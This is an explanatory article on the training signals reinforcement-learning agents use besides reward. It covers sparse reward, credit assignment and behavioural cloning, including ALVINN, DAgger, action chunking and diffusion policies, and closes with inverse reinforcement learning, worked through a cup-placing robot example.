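# Forms of supervision beyond the reward function: imitation, self-supervised prediction and auxiliary objectives in reinforcement learning

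## Why would an agent need any signal besides its reward?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that makes a series of decisions, learns from the results of its actions. The agent receives a number called the reward after it acts, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that play Go at a superhuman level, teach robots to walk, and improve the reasoning of language models. In supervised learning, by contrast, each training example pairs an input with the correct output. The reward measures how good the agent's action was but doesn't show what a better action would have been.

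Researchers therefore often train agents on other signals as well: recordings of people doing the task, inferences about what those people wanted, predictions of what a camera will show next, and side tasks such as estimating depth.

### The loop

Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. At each step, the robot receives an observation, which consists of a camera image and the angles of its joints. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps the observation to an action, such as a small movement of the hand. The action changes the world, and the robot receives a new observation. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout, or episode. In this example, a rollout lasts 50 steps, and the robot has four possible actions at each step. (Real arms move over a continuous range, but four actions keep the arithmetic simple.) The robot receives a reward of 1 at the end if the cup is standing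 on the shelf, and 0 otherwise.

The example is close to what people teach and build. Stanford's course *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that hangs up a towel. Ten seconds of camera images and joint readings at 20 per second make 200 steps, and the reward is 1 when the towel is on the hook and 0 otherwise. One of the real-robot tasks in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) (RL stands for reinforcement learning) gives a reward of 10 when the robot has lifted a cup to at least 0.20 metres. The only other reward terms are light penalties on joint velocity and action rate.

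The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a success 49 steps away adds about 0.61 to the return. Chance affects both the world and the policy, so training maximises the expected return, which is the average over many possible rollouts. The value function V(s) is the expected return from situation s if the agent keeps following its current policy. Without discounting, if a cup robot succeeds in 5% of episodes, the value at the start is 0.05. Once the cup is firmly in its hand, the value might be 0.4.

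### Sparse reward and credit assignment

The cup robot's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step. A new policy moves the arm more or less at random and may run for thousands of episodes without getting the cup onto the shelf. Hare (2019) points out in *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* that in extreme cases the agent never finds a reward and so never learns the task.

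An agent must first find a success, which is a problem of exploration. It must then work out which of its many earlier actions led to that success, which is the problem of credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace this second problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who described it in 1961. They illustrate it with a small maze in which only the first move determines whether the agent reaches the reward. The later moves have no effect on the outcome, but they precede the reward just as the first move does.

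In the basic version of policy gradients, a common family of training methods, the update for every action in a rollout is proportional to the reward of the whole rollout. If the robot knocks the cup over, stands it up again, grasps it and places it on the shelf, training makes the knock more likely as well as the grasp. The difference emerges only across many rollouts, because those with knocks succeed less often than those with clean grasps. A value function can speed this up by giving a lower estimate of future reward once the cup topples, but the agent has to learn those estimates from the same rare rewards.

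Language agents have this problem too. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck for models that reason at length and models that use tools, when their only feedback is whether they solved the task.

Rewarding the robot more often does not by itself make learning easier. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) shows this by adding the same positive constant to the reward at every step. The reward is no longer sparse, but the best policy is unchanged and the agent is no closer to finding it. According to the paper, what matters is I(A; Z | S), the amount of information that the action A carries about the return Z when the state S is known. The paper calls a problem information-sparse when this quantity stays below a small threshold for every policy the agent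 might start with. If no early rollout reaches the shelf, all actions lead to the same return and the quantity is zero, with or without the constant. A bonus for moving the hand nearer to the cup raises it, because approaching and retreating then lead to different returns.

Bonuses of this kind go by the name of reward shaping. One well-studied form, which *Beyond Pixels* (2026) applies to robots with 0-or-1 rewards, uses a function φ that scores situations and pays the agent for improvements in the score:

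R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s is the situation before the action and s′ is the one after it. Any policy that is optimal with the bonus (under R′) is also optimal without it (under R). But someone still has to find a useful φ. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of frequent rewards as engineering work that designers may have to repeat when the task changes. It adds that local progress may not lead to completion. For example, a robot can become very good at bringing its hand to the cup but no better at lifting it. The paper's alternative scores a whole trajectory by how far it fell short of a formal statement of the task, which helps when someone can write that statement.

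### How many bits, and which ones

Information theory allows a rough comparison between a reward and a demonstration. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, the formula that the essay *bits per sample* uses to compare the two kinds of training. At a 5% success rate this comes to 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits per episode. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50%. At one success in 10,000 episodes the figure is about 0.0015, and for a robot that succeeds 95% of the time it is back to 0.29.

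A demonstration shows the robot which action to take at every step. If the policy considers all four actions equally likely, learning which one the demonstrator took provides log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a 50-step demonstration provides at most 100 bits. The robot would need about 350 episodes at 0.29 bits each to get as much from its reward. The demonstration provides less information as the policy improves. An action that the policy already gave probability q provides −log₂ q bits, so a policy that gives the demonstrator's choice 90% probability at every step gains fewer than 8 bits from the whole demonstration.

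The gap is far wider for language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of training text (a word or fragment of a word) gives a model at most about 16 bits early in pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text, and perhaps 3 bits by the end. A pass-or-fail reward after 10,000 tokens of reasoning gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates a total of 320,000 bits for a whole run of reinforcement learning on mathematics, based on about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each and one bit per attempt. These figures are all upper limits, and a model may learn much less.

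Some bits in a demonstration are more useful than others. Suppose a cup robot that chooses its actions at random succeeds 5% of the time, and nothing else in its world depends on chance. Then one in twenty of the 4⁵⁰ possible action sequences puts the cup on the shelf. Specifying a single sequence takes 100 bits, but narrowing the full set to the successful sequences takes only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The other 95.7 bits identify which successful sequence was demonstrated, including details such as whether the hand came from the left or paused at step 12. Some details may matter, such as a gentle grip that breaks fewer cups, but the recording doesn't show which ones matter and which are just habit.

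*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about language models and tests it. Features of an answer that affect the reward correlate with it, while irrelevant ones average out over repeated attempts. A model that copies a worked solution has to treat every token as equally informative. If that is right, learning from reward should require training fewer parameters (the network's adjustable numbers). The researchers trained only 13 of a model's roughly 7.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. From a baseline of 76%, reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 91% and training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 trained parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. The paper also lists a score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from other work, so the gap between the two methods is better established than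 the size of either gain. Training on worked solutions also did better when it could change a million parameters or more.

The result does not carry over to a robot that starts from nothing, because the model had already learned language and a good deal of mathematics and needed only a small adjustment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026; LLM stands for large language model) explains the result mainly by this prior learning. Reward bits are few but concern exactly the outcome the designers want, so they are enough when the model is already close to a solution. They are far too few to teach a language from scratch. A cup robot with random initial weights would have to learn from its reward what a cup looks like, how its arm moves and what happens when fingers close on a handle. The thousands of camera images in its rollouts contain evidence on all of this,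 but training on reward alone makes very little use of it. The *bits per sample* essay makes a similar point about an experienced entrepreneur, who got very little of her knowledge from whether her last company succeeded.

### Where the other signals come from

University courses on deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with many-layered neural networks) have a standard grouping of the alternatives to reward. Two sets of notes on the opening lecture of Berkeley's course, *Introduction and Course Overview* and *CS285 DRL Notes-Lecture 1 Introduction* (2026), both list three other forms of supervision: learning from demonstrations, by copying the behaviour or inferring the reward behind it; learning from observing the world, which includes learning to predict; and learning from other tasks. The table follows this grouping and adds extra sensors.

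| Signal | What the data contain | What the network learns to predict | Who or what supplies it | Does the agent still need a reward or goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated actions | Observations, each with the action the demonstrator took | The demonstrator's action | A person, a program or another policy | No, if matching the demonstrator is enough |
| Inferred intentions | The demonstrator's behaviour, or only its results | The reward or goal that would explain the behaviour | A demonstrator who acts with some purpose | No hand-written one; the inferred reward or goal takes its place |
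| Observed consequences | What the sensors registered next, often with the action that came before | The next observation, or a summary of it | The world, through the agent's own sensors or through video | Yes, to choose among the predicted futures |
| Auxiliary task: another sensor | A second measurement of the same scene, such as depth | That measurement, from the camera image | A sensor or a simulator | Yes |
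| Auxiliary task: a related task | Experience of another task, with its own rewards or labels | Actions, values or labels for that task | Whoever designed the other task | Yes, for the main task |

Behavioural cloning means copying actions through supervised training, and inverse reinforcement learning means inferring the reward. A world model is a network that predicts the consequences of actions. An auxiliary task is any extra training objective that shares the agent's network and is meant to improve the main task.

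The signals help with different problems. Jayaraman (2025), in *Intro To Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, writes that imitation largely avoids both exploration and credit assignment, because a teacher has already shown what to do. Prediction does not directly solve either problem. It can teach the cup robot that an unsupported cup falls, but not whether anybody wants the cup on the shelf. The signals also differ in cost, and Stanford lists the cost of demonstrations and detailed rewards among the reasons so many algorithms exist. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) argues that large sets of demonstrations, internet pre-training and human annotation are often unavailable, and aims to learn from the success signal alone.

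### Adding a signal to the objective

Training a network means reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. In supervised learning, the loss compares the network's output with a label, such as a demonstrator's action. Self-supervised learning also compares the output with a target, but the target comes from the data itself, so no person has to label anything. For example, a robot can record an image, move, and record another, and the network learns to predict the second image from the first.

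When a designer wants one network to learn from two signals at once, the usual objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_main + λ · L_extra

For the cup robot, L_main might be the negative of the expected return, so that lowering the loss raises the return, and L_extra might be the average squared error of its depth estimates. The weight λ sets how much the extra loss influences training. The robot learns from reward alone when λ = 0, and learns mainly to estimate depth when λ is very large. Because the two losses have unrelated units, no value of λ is an obvious choice, and designers generally find one by trial and error. Each further signal adds another term with its own weight.

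The terms affect one another through the layers they share. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 numbers, which the first layers of the network might condense into a vector of a few hundred. That vector is the latent state, the network's summary of an observation or a history of observations. One set of further layers turns it into an action, another turns it into a depth estimate, and errors from both change the layers that produce it. During a long run of failures every reward is 0, so the basic policy gradient is also 0 and the reward term changes nothing in the network. The depth term keeps improving the latent state, and the policy may need fewer successes later because the latent state already contains the distance to the cup.

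## What happens when an agent copies demonstrated actions?

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on recorded pairs of an observation oₜ and the demonstrator's action aₜ. It looks for the policy π that gives those actions the highest total log-probability:

maximise Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ)

The sum covers every step of every demonstration. If the cup robot's policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9, that step contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the step contributes −4.6, so training corrects the policy most strongly where it gave the demonstrated action a very low probability.

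When an action is continuous, such as a steering angle, the policy must output a distribution over numbers. The simplest choice is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the predicted action. Maximising the log-probability of the recorded action then amounts to minimising its squared distance from the predicted one, which is ordinary regression.

One of the first systems of this kind was ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a network with 29 hidden units. It took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and coarse laser range readings as input, and 45 of its outputs stood for steering directions. This first version learned from computed steering targets, not yet from a human driver. Pomerleau generated 1,200 artificial road images, and the target for each was the curve that would bring the van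 to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead. The trained network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

A human driver's steering soon replaced the computed targets. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a smaller network learned from about five minutes of human driving and then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. But a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of recovering after drifting towards the edge. Pomerleau created these examples with software that made 14 altered copies of each camera image, shifted by up to 1.25 metres and rotated by up to 6 degrees, and computed the steering that would correct each displacement.

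### How small mistakes grow

Recovery matters because a policy's output affects its later inputs. If a driving policy steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from further left. After several such errors, the image may resemble nothing in the training data, and the policy is then more likely to make another mistake. Researchers call this compounding error. A program that labels photographs doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next one it receives.

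Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. A short argument gives the bound. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action at step t of the demonstrator's own runs, and let ε be the average over all steps. Until its first mistake, the clone is in exactly the situations that the demonstrator would have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that the training data guarantee nothing, and each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onwards may cost the full 1. Adding these up gives

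extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = εT²

One factor of T counts the opportunities to make a mistake, and the other counts the steps that a single mistake can spoil.

With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the bound allows all 100 steps to be bad. If mistakes occur independently and the robot can never recover from one, step t is bad with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of bad steps is about 37. If the robot corrects every mistake immediately, the expected number is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With a 0.1% error rate and no recovery, the expected number is 4.9 for a task of 100 steps and 18.8 for one of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of bad steps.

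### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), proposed a way to collect the missing examples. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Run that policy and record the observations it reaches.
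3. Ask the demonstrator which action would have been right for each of these observations.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train again on the whole collection.
5. Return to step 2 with the new policy.

In the early rounds, the demonstrator can share control with the learner so that a poor policy does not spend all its time in hopeless situations. *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) gives the combined policy as πₜ = βₜπ* + (1 − βₜ)π̂ₜ, where π* is the demonstrator's policy, π̂ₜ is the learner's policy in round t, and βₜ is the demonstrator's share of control.

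DAgger trains on the situations that the learner itself gets into, which changes the bound. Let ε′ be the error rate in those situations. Let μ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards, a quantity that Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, call the recoverability parameter. Now imagine that the learner controls only the first step of a run and the demonstrator does the rest, then that the learner controls the first two steps, and so on up to T. Each additional step under the learner's control costs at most μ, and only when the learner errs at that step. The total is

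extra cost ≤ μ · ε′ · T

If a robot can right a tilted cup in one step, μ is 1, and a 1% error rate over 100 steps again gives a bound of about 1. If a wrong move smashes the cup, DAgger can't teach the policy to recover, so μ may be close to 100 and the bound about as bad as the quadratic one.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested the method on a 3D racing game, Super Tux Kart, with a human demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator. It outperformed earlier approaches on both. A planning program can label any number of situations, but labeling is harder for a person, who has to be available in every round and name the right steering angle for moments when the policy was driving, without feeling how the vehicle responds. The method also requires a half-trained policy to act in the world, which may be dangerous. In a variant called human-gated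 DAgger, or HG-DAgger, a person watches the policy, takes over when it is about to fail, and supplies a correction from that point. For language models, a larger model can serve as the demonstrator, which is known as on-policy distillation.

### When length stops mattering

The quadratic bound suggests that a long task needs either far more demonstrations or a demonstrator on call. Foster and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it needs neither, and that the usual log-probability objective is enough. With n demonstrations, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

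J(demonstrator) − J(clone) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the expected return, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training chooses from. The length T does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, a reward of 1 for success, and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 85/n, so 850 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the demonstrator's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

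Foster and colleagues' proof limits the share of rollouts in which the clone ever departs from the demonstrator. This works because the log-probabilities of the actions in a demonstration add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the objective fits entire sequences. A departure can lower the total reward by at most R, however early it comes.

The result is compatible with the figure of 37 bad steps, which assumed that mistakes are independent. With independent mistakes at a rate of 1%, 63% of 100-step rollouts contain at least one mistake. A policy with the same average error rate could instead make all its mistakes in one rollout out of every hundred, and its expected number of bad steps per rollout would be 1. Both policies have the same per-step error rate, so a bound based on that rate has to allow for the worse of the two.

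Several conditions limit the guarantee:

- One of the candidate policies must match the demonstrator exactly.
- The demonstrator must be deterministic. With a demonstrator who sometimes varies, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the data.
- The policy must use the same parameters at every step, as practically all neural-network policies do. If each step had a separate policy, log|Π| would grow with T.
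- The total reward must stay within a fixed range. If every step can pay up to 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with length.

Foster and colleagues also show that, under these conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on the guarantee for every class of policies. Consistent with the theory, the gap between clone and demonstrator did not grow with episode length in their experiments on a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beam Rider. They caution that interaction may still help in situations the analysis does not cover, such as when the network cannot represent the demonstrator exactly.

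### Continuous actions

A clone can exactly match a choice among four actions, but however much data it has, it cannot exactly match a steering angle of 2.317 degrees, so a small difference remains at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this undermines both the quadratic bound and the guarantee that does not depend on episode length, because both rely on how often the clone's action equals the demonstrator's. With continuous actions, the two may never be equal, even if they are always close.

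Small differences between the clone and the demonstrator can lead to large errors even in a stable system, meaning one in which the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues prove this by constructing families of tasks in which both the system and the demonstrator's control of it are stable, but the clone's error over T steps of execution is at least about 1.05ᵀ times its error on the training data, up to a ceiling. That factor is 131 for 100 steps and over 17,000 for 200.

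For example, suppose a robot's hand is slightly to one side of the demonstrated path, and the offset would halve at each step if the robot kept to its planned commands. The demonstrator never drifted, so the data contain no examples of how to respond to an offset, and the network's response depends on how it happens to generalise. If it adds a push in the wrong direction equal to 0.55 times the offset, the new offset is 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05 times the old one. An offset of 1 millimetre then grows to 13 centimetres in 100 steps, when it would have shrunk without the network's response.

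The proof uses two possible systems that fit the demonstrations equally well, but the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. A policy that ignored every offset would be safe in both systems but would no longer match the demonstrations. A cleverer learning algorithm does not help. As long as the learner cannot practise in the environment, the result also covers inverse reinforcement learning, including its adversarial form, which trains a second network to distinguish the clone from the demonstrator.

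The theorem applies to policies that are smooth, use only the current state, and are equally random in every state. Policies that break one of these conditions can avoid the problem it describes, and so can ordinary cloning if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. The problem is worse in unstable systems, where Simchowitz and colleagues show that no algorithm learning only from the demonstrator's normal runs can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Rounding the actions to a fixed set of values does not restore the discrete guarantee, because the rounding errors can compound in the same way.

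The two theories concern different problems. The result of Foster and colleagues can apply to a language model that picks its next token from a finite list, but it is not guaranteed to hold for a robot arm with continuous commands.

### Action chunks and deliberate noise

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two ways to avoid the exponential growth.

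An action chunk is a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts from one observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before it queries the policy again. In a stable system, this gives disturbances time to fade. Suppose the robot in the example above executes four actions at a time, and only the first contains the mistaken push. The offset grows by a factor of 1.05 and then halves three times, which leaves 13% of the original offset. A policy that reacted at all four steps would have increased it by 22%.

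Zhang and colleagues prove that if the chunks are long enough, the execution error is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The chunks need not be very long, since the required length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system. But the robot must execute the whole chunk, because a policy that predicts ten actions and carries out only the first before predicting again is still exposed to exponential growth in error.

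The proof requires the system to be stable without corrections from the policy. Robot arms often meet this condition when the policy outputs target positions for the hand and a fast low-level controller moves the hand to them. For systems that don't, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding noise during some of the demonstrations. The demonstrator chooses an action, the machine executes it with a small random change, and the dataset records the action the demonstrator intended. The noise pushes the system off course, and the demonstrator's next actions show how to return. Pomerleau's shifted road images also served to teach recovery.

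This noisy data collection happens once, before training, so the demonstrator does not need to return for further rounds as in DAgger. In simulated running tasks, it matched or outperformed more elaborate interactive methods. Some demonstrations must be noise-free, because the noisy ones follow a slightly different path on average and a policy trained only on them would reproduce the difference. The proof also assumes smooth dynamics and a demonstrator who can recover from small disturbances.

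### Why chunks help on actual robots

Nearly every large robot-training project since 2023 has used action chunks, and some policies run for as long as a second without a new observation. The usual explanation is that chunks reduce compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tests this against another explanation, that human demonstrators act on information the policy does not receive.

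Most robot policies take only the latest one or two camera frames as input. A person demonstrating how to open a drawer may grip the handle, pause for half a second and then pull. The frames during the pause all look alike, so the policy's input doesn't indicate how long the pause has lasted. The policy therefore learns to pull with some probability at each step, and it may pull too early or keep waiting. It can avoid this problem by predicting a whole chunk of actions that contains both the pause and the pull.

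Zeng and colleagues trained policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, and varied how many of those actions the robot executed before the policy predicted again. When the demonstrations came from people, a medium number worked best on all four simulated tasks. When they came from programs that used only the information available to the policy, executing one action worked best, and success fell as the robot executed more. In one task, attaching a leg to a table, the researchers added hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program, and executing more actions before predicting again became better once more.

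They used HG-DAgger on the same task to test the role of compounding error. Starting from policies trained on 200 demonstrations, they let each one run, marked by hand when a failed attempt needed help, reset the simulation to that moment, and recorded a correction. They did three rounds of 40 corrections for each of five execution lengths. If long execution helped mainly by limiting compounding error, these corrections should have favoured the policies that consulted a new observation most often. Results shifted slightly in that direction for the program that used only visible information. They did not shift noticeably for the program with pauses and hidden plans, and the robot kept aligning the table leg without inserting it. The corrections contained the same kinds of pauses and repetitions, so they could not remove the ambiguity.

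With only 100 demonstrations, however, even the policy that had copied the simple program did best when it executed four actions at a time. This advantage disappeared with 200 demonstrations. The effect of data size may explain why Zhang and colleagues, who used 50 and 100 demonstrations in one of their main robot tests, found a clear benefit from chunks even with a demonstrator who had no hidden information. Compounding error seems to matter most when data are scarce, although the HG-DAgger evidence comes from one simulated task.

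If missing history is the problem, a policy with a longer memory should do well even when it reacts quickly. With 1,000 demonstrations of the table task, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best two-frame policy. The differences were larger on a real two-armed robot that had to tip a single pill out of a bottle. Increasing the number of actions executed at a time from two to eight raised success from 50% to 75% with two frames, but lowered it from 90% to 60% with eight frames. Each percentage comes from 20 trials, so the reversal is more convincing than any single figure.

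In the same month, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) published a different analysis, *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* They built policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These delayed policies never commit to a sequence of actions, but they can still reproduce a pause because an observation from before the pause shows when it began. The robot had also drifted less at the time of the older observation. The table gives success rates in percent on some of their simulated tasks.

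| Tasks | One action from the current observation | Action chunks | One action, fixed delay | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 household and tabletop tasks) | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Libero-10 (10 longer tasks) | 19.8 | 88.7 | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

A fixed delay is enough on the Libero tasks but not on the two Robomimic tasks, where the researchers recovered most of the difference by choosing the delay at random at each step. They conclude that a policy trained on chunks contains many predictors, each relating an action to an observation of a different age, and that using all of them has the same benefit as averaging the forecasts of several models.

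The two groups agree that human pauses and habits partly explain why chunks help, but disagree on how much. Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation across tasks between how much a demonstrator depends on history and how much chunks help. They also report that policies with a long history as input usually perform very poorly, whereas Zeng and colleagues got their best results from such policies. The amount of data may explain much of this difference. The Libero tasks come with 50 demonstrations each, while Zeng and colleagues mostly used 200 or more. Zeng and colleagues also used a network designed for long histories.

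### Several valid actions

Demonstrators also differ from one another. Suppose a box stands in the road, and half the recorded drivers steer 20 degrees left while the other half steer 20 degrees right. The single prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, 0 degrees, so a regression policy drives straight into the box even with unlimited data.

ALVINN had a related difficulty at forks in the road. Its 45 steering outputs could represent both directions at once, but the stronger one kept changing, so the van's steering oscillated.

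Diffusion and flow policies can represent several separate actions without averaging them. Both begin with random numbers and turn them into an action in several small steps, guided by the observation. In a common form of flow training, the designer takes a demonstrated action a and a random value z, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

x = (1 − τ)z + τa

The network receives x, τ and the observation, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To act, the policy draws a new z and follows the predicted directions from τ = 0 to τ = 1. A diffusion policy is similar, but its network usually learns to predict the noise in a corrupted action so that the policy can remove it gradually.

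The network is itself trained by regression, but the result does not collapse to the average because the prediction depends on x. If x is somewhat to the left, it more probably came from a driver who steered left, so the network predicts a direction further left. Random starting values therefore end at 20 degrees left or 20 degrees right, and almost never at 0.

A policy that samples a new action at every step may choose a valid action each time and still be inconsistent, going left, then right, then left again. In a simulated kitchen, one of Zeng and colleagues' robots moved towards a light switch, changed course towards a stove knob, and collided with it. Action chunks reduce this switching, and so does a longer memory, because recent frames show which option the robot has already begun.

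This ability may not explain why diffusion and flow policies succeed on standard tests. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared them with regression policies on 28 benchmarks and rejected several popular explanations of their advantage. They attribute the advantage mostly to combining noise during training with computation in several supervised steps. Lazzati and colleagues found that their own diffusion policies rarely produced clearly separate alternatives. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest why such policies could help even when only one action is correct. A diffusion policy's randomness can vary from state to state, so their lower bound for simple policies does not apply to diffusion policies. In their simulation of a stable but difficult system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than regression, and action chunks reduced the error further.

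### Copying the wrong cue

A clone can also fail because it has learned to respond to something that merely accompanies the right action. Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. The edges of the road were faint, and an inspection of the hidden units showed that the network relied heavily on the position of the ditch.

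This failure is known as causal confusion, and giving the policy more information can make it worse. If the action changes only four times in a 50-step demonstration, a policy that receives the previous action as input can predict 45 of the 49 later actions correctly by repeating it. It will also score well on new recordings by the same demonstrator, because the pattern holds there. When the policy is in control, the previous action is its own, so a robot that starts by standing still may never move. Even if the previous action is not an input, a network can often infer it from the difference between two camera frames. Zeng and colleagues name causal confusion as the reason most robot policies use such a short history, which creates much of the need for chunks.

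More demonstrations do not solve the problem if the cue and the action occur together in all of them. Pomerleau advised varying the training situations enough to break such links, and driving along the dirt road in the other direction would have done so. DAgger can also break them. When the robot stands still for too long and the demonstrator labels those moments "move", repeating the previous action becomes a poor way to predict the label.

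## How can an agent infer what a demonstrator wants?

Eighteen-month-old children often help an adult whose action has gone wrong. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested this in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006). In one task, an adult hanging up washing dropped a clothes peg and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. In another, he carried a stack of magazines to a closed cabinet and bumped into its doors. Many children handed him the peg or opened the doors, although he gave them no reward or praise. They helped much less in control trials, such as when he had thrown the peg down on purpose. The difference was statistically significant in six of the ten tasks, and 22 of the 24 children helped at least once.

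A peg on the floor looks the same whether the adult dropped it or threw it, so the children must have responded to what he was trying to do. He also did not open the cabinet doors himself, so a robot that cloned his movements would walk up to the cabinet and bump into it.

### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind a demonstrator's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Given an environment and a demonstrator who acts optimally in it, the task is to find a reward function R such that, for every policy π,

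E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ) | demonstrator] ≥ E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ) | π]

This condition requires that no other policy earn a higher expected return under R than the demonstrator's. Many reward functions meet it, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell preferred the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and they found it by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum under linear constraints.

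The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour directly is that the reward may still apply when the situation changes. If someone raises the cup robot's shelf by 10 centimetres, a cloned policy may keep moving the arm to the old height. A robot that has inferred the reward "the cup is standing on the shelf" can plan or practise new movements. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell with the observation that rewards transfer better than policies, because even a slight change in the environment can make the old policy a poor one. In a common example from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), demonstrations are easy to collect in a simulator, but the robot must work in the real world, with different physics and extra constraints. Transfer can still fail, since two rewards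 that explain the same behaviour in the old setting may lead to different behaviour in the new one.

### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that an agent can perform about as well as the demonstrator without finding the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = θ · φ(s)

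For a driver, the features φ might be miles of motorway and number of turns, and the weights θ express how much the driver likes or dislikes each. The expected return of a policy is then θ · μ(π), where the feature counts μ(π) are the average totals of each feature over a trip. If the demonstrator averages 6 motorway miles and 4 turns, any policy with the same averages earns the same return, whatever the weights are. A policy with similar averages earns nearly the same return. For example, if every weight is between −1 and 1 and each average is off by 0.1, the return differs by at most 0.2.

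The algorithm finds such a policy in a loop, which Barnes, in *Introduction to Imitation Learning*, summarises as running reinforcement learning, comparing and updating the reward:

1. Train a policy on the current reward and measure its feature counts.
2. Find the weights, within a fixed size limit, under which the demonstrator outperforms the policy by the most.
3. Use these weights as the new reward and repeat until the feature counts are close.

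If the demonstrator uses motorways but the first policy avoids them, the next reward function rewards motorway miles. If the resulting policy drives more motorway miles than the demonstrator did, the reward for them falls. Abbeel and Ng proved that this process ends after a small number of rounds.

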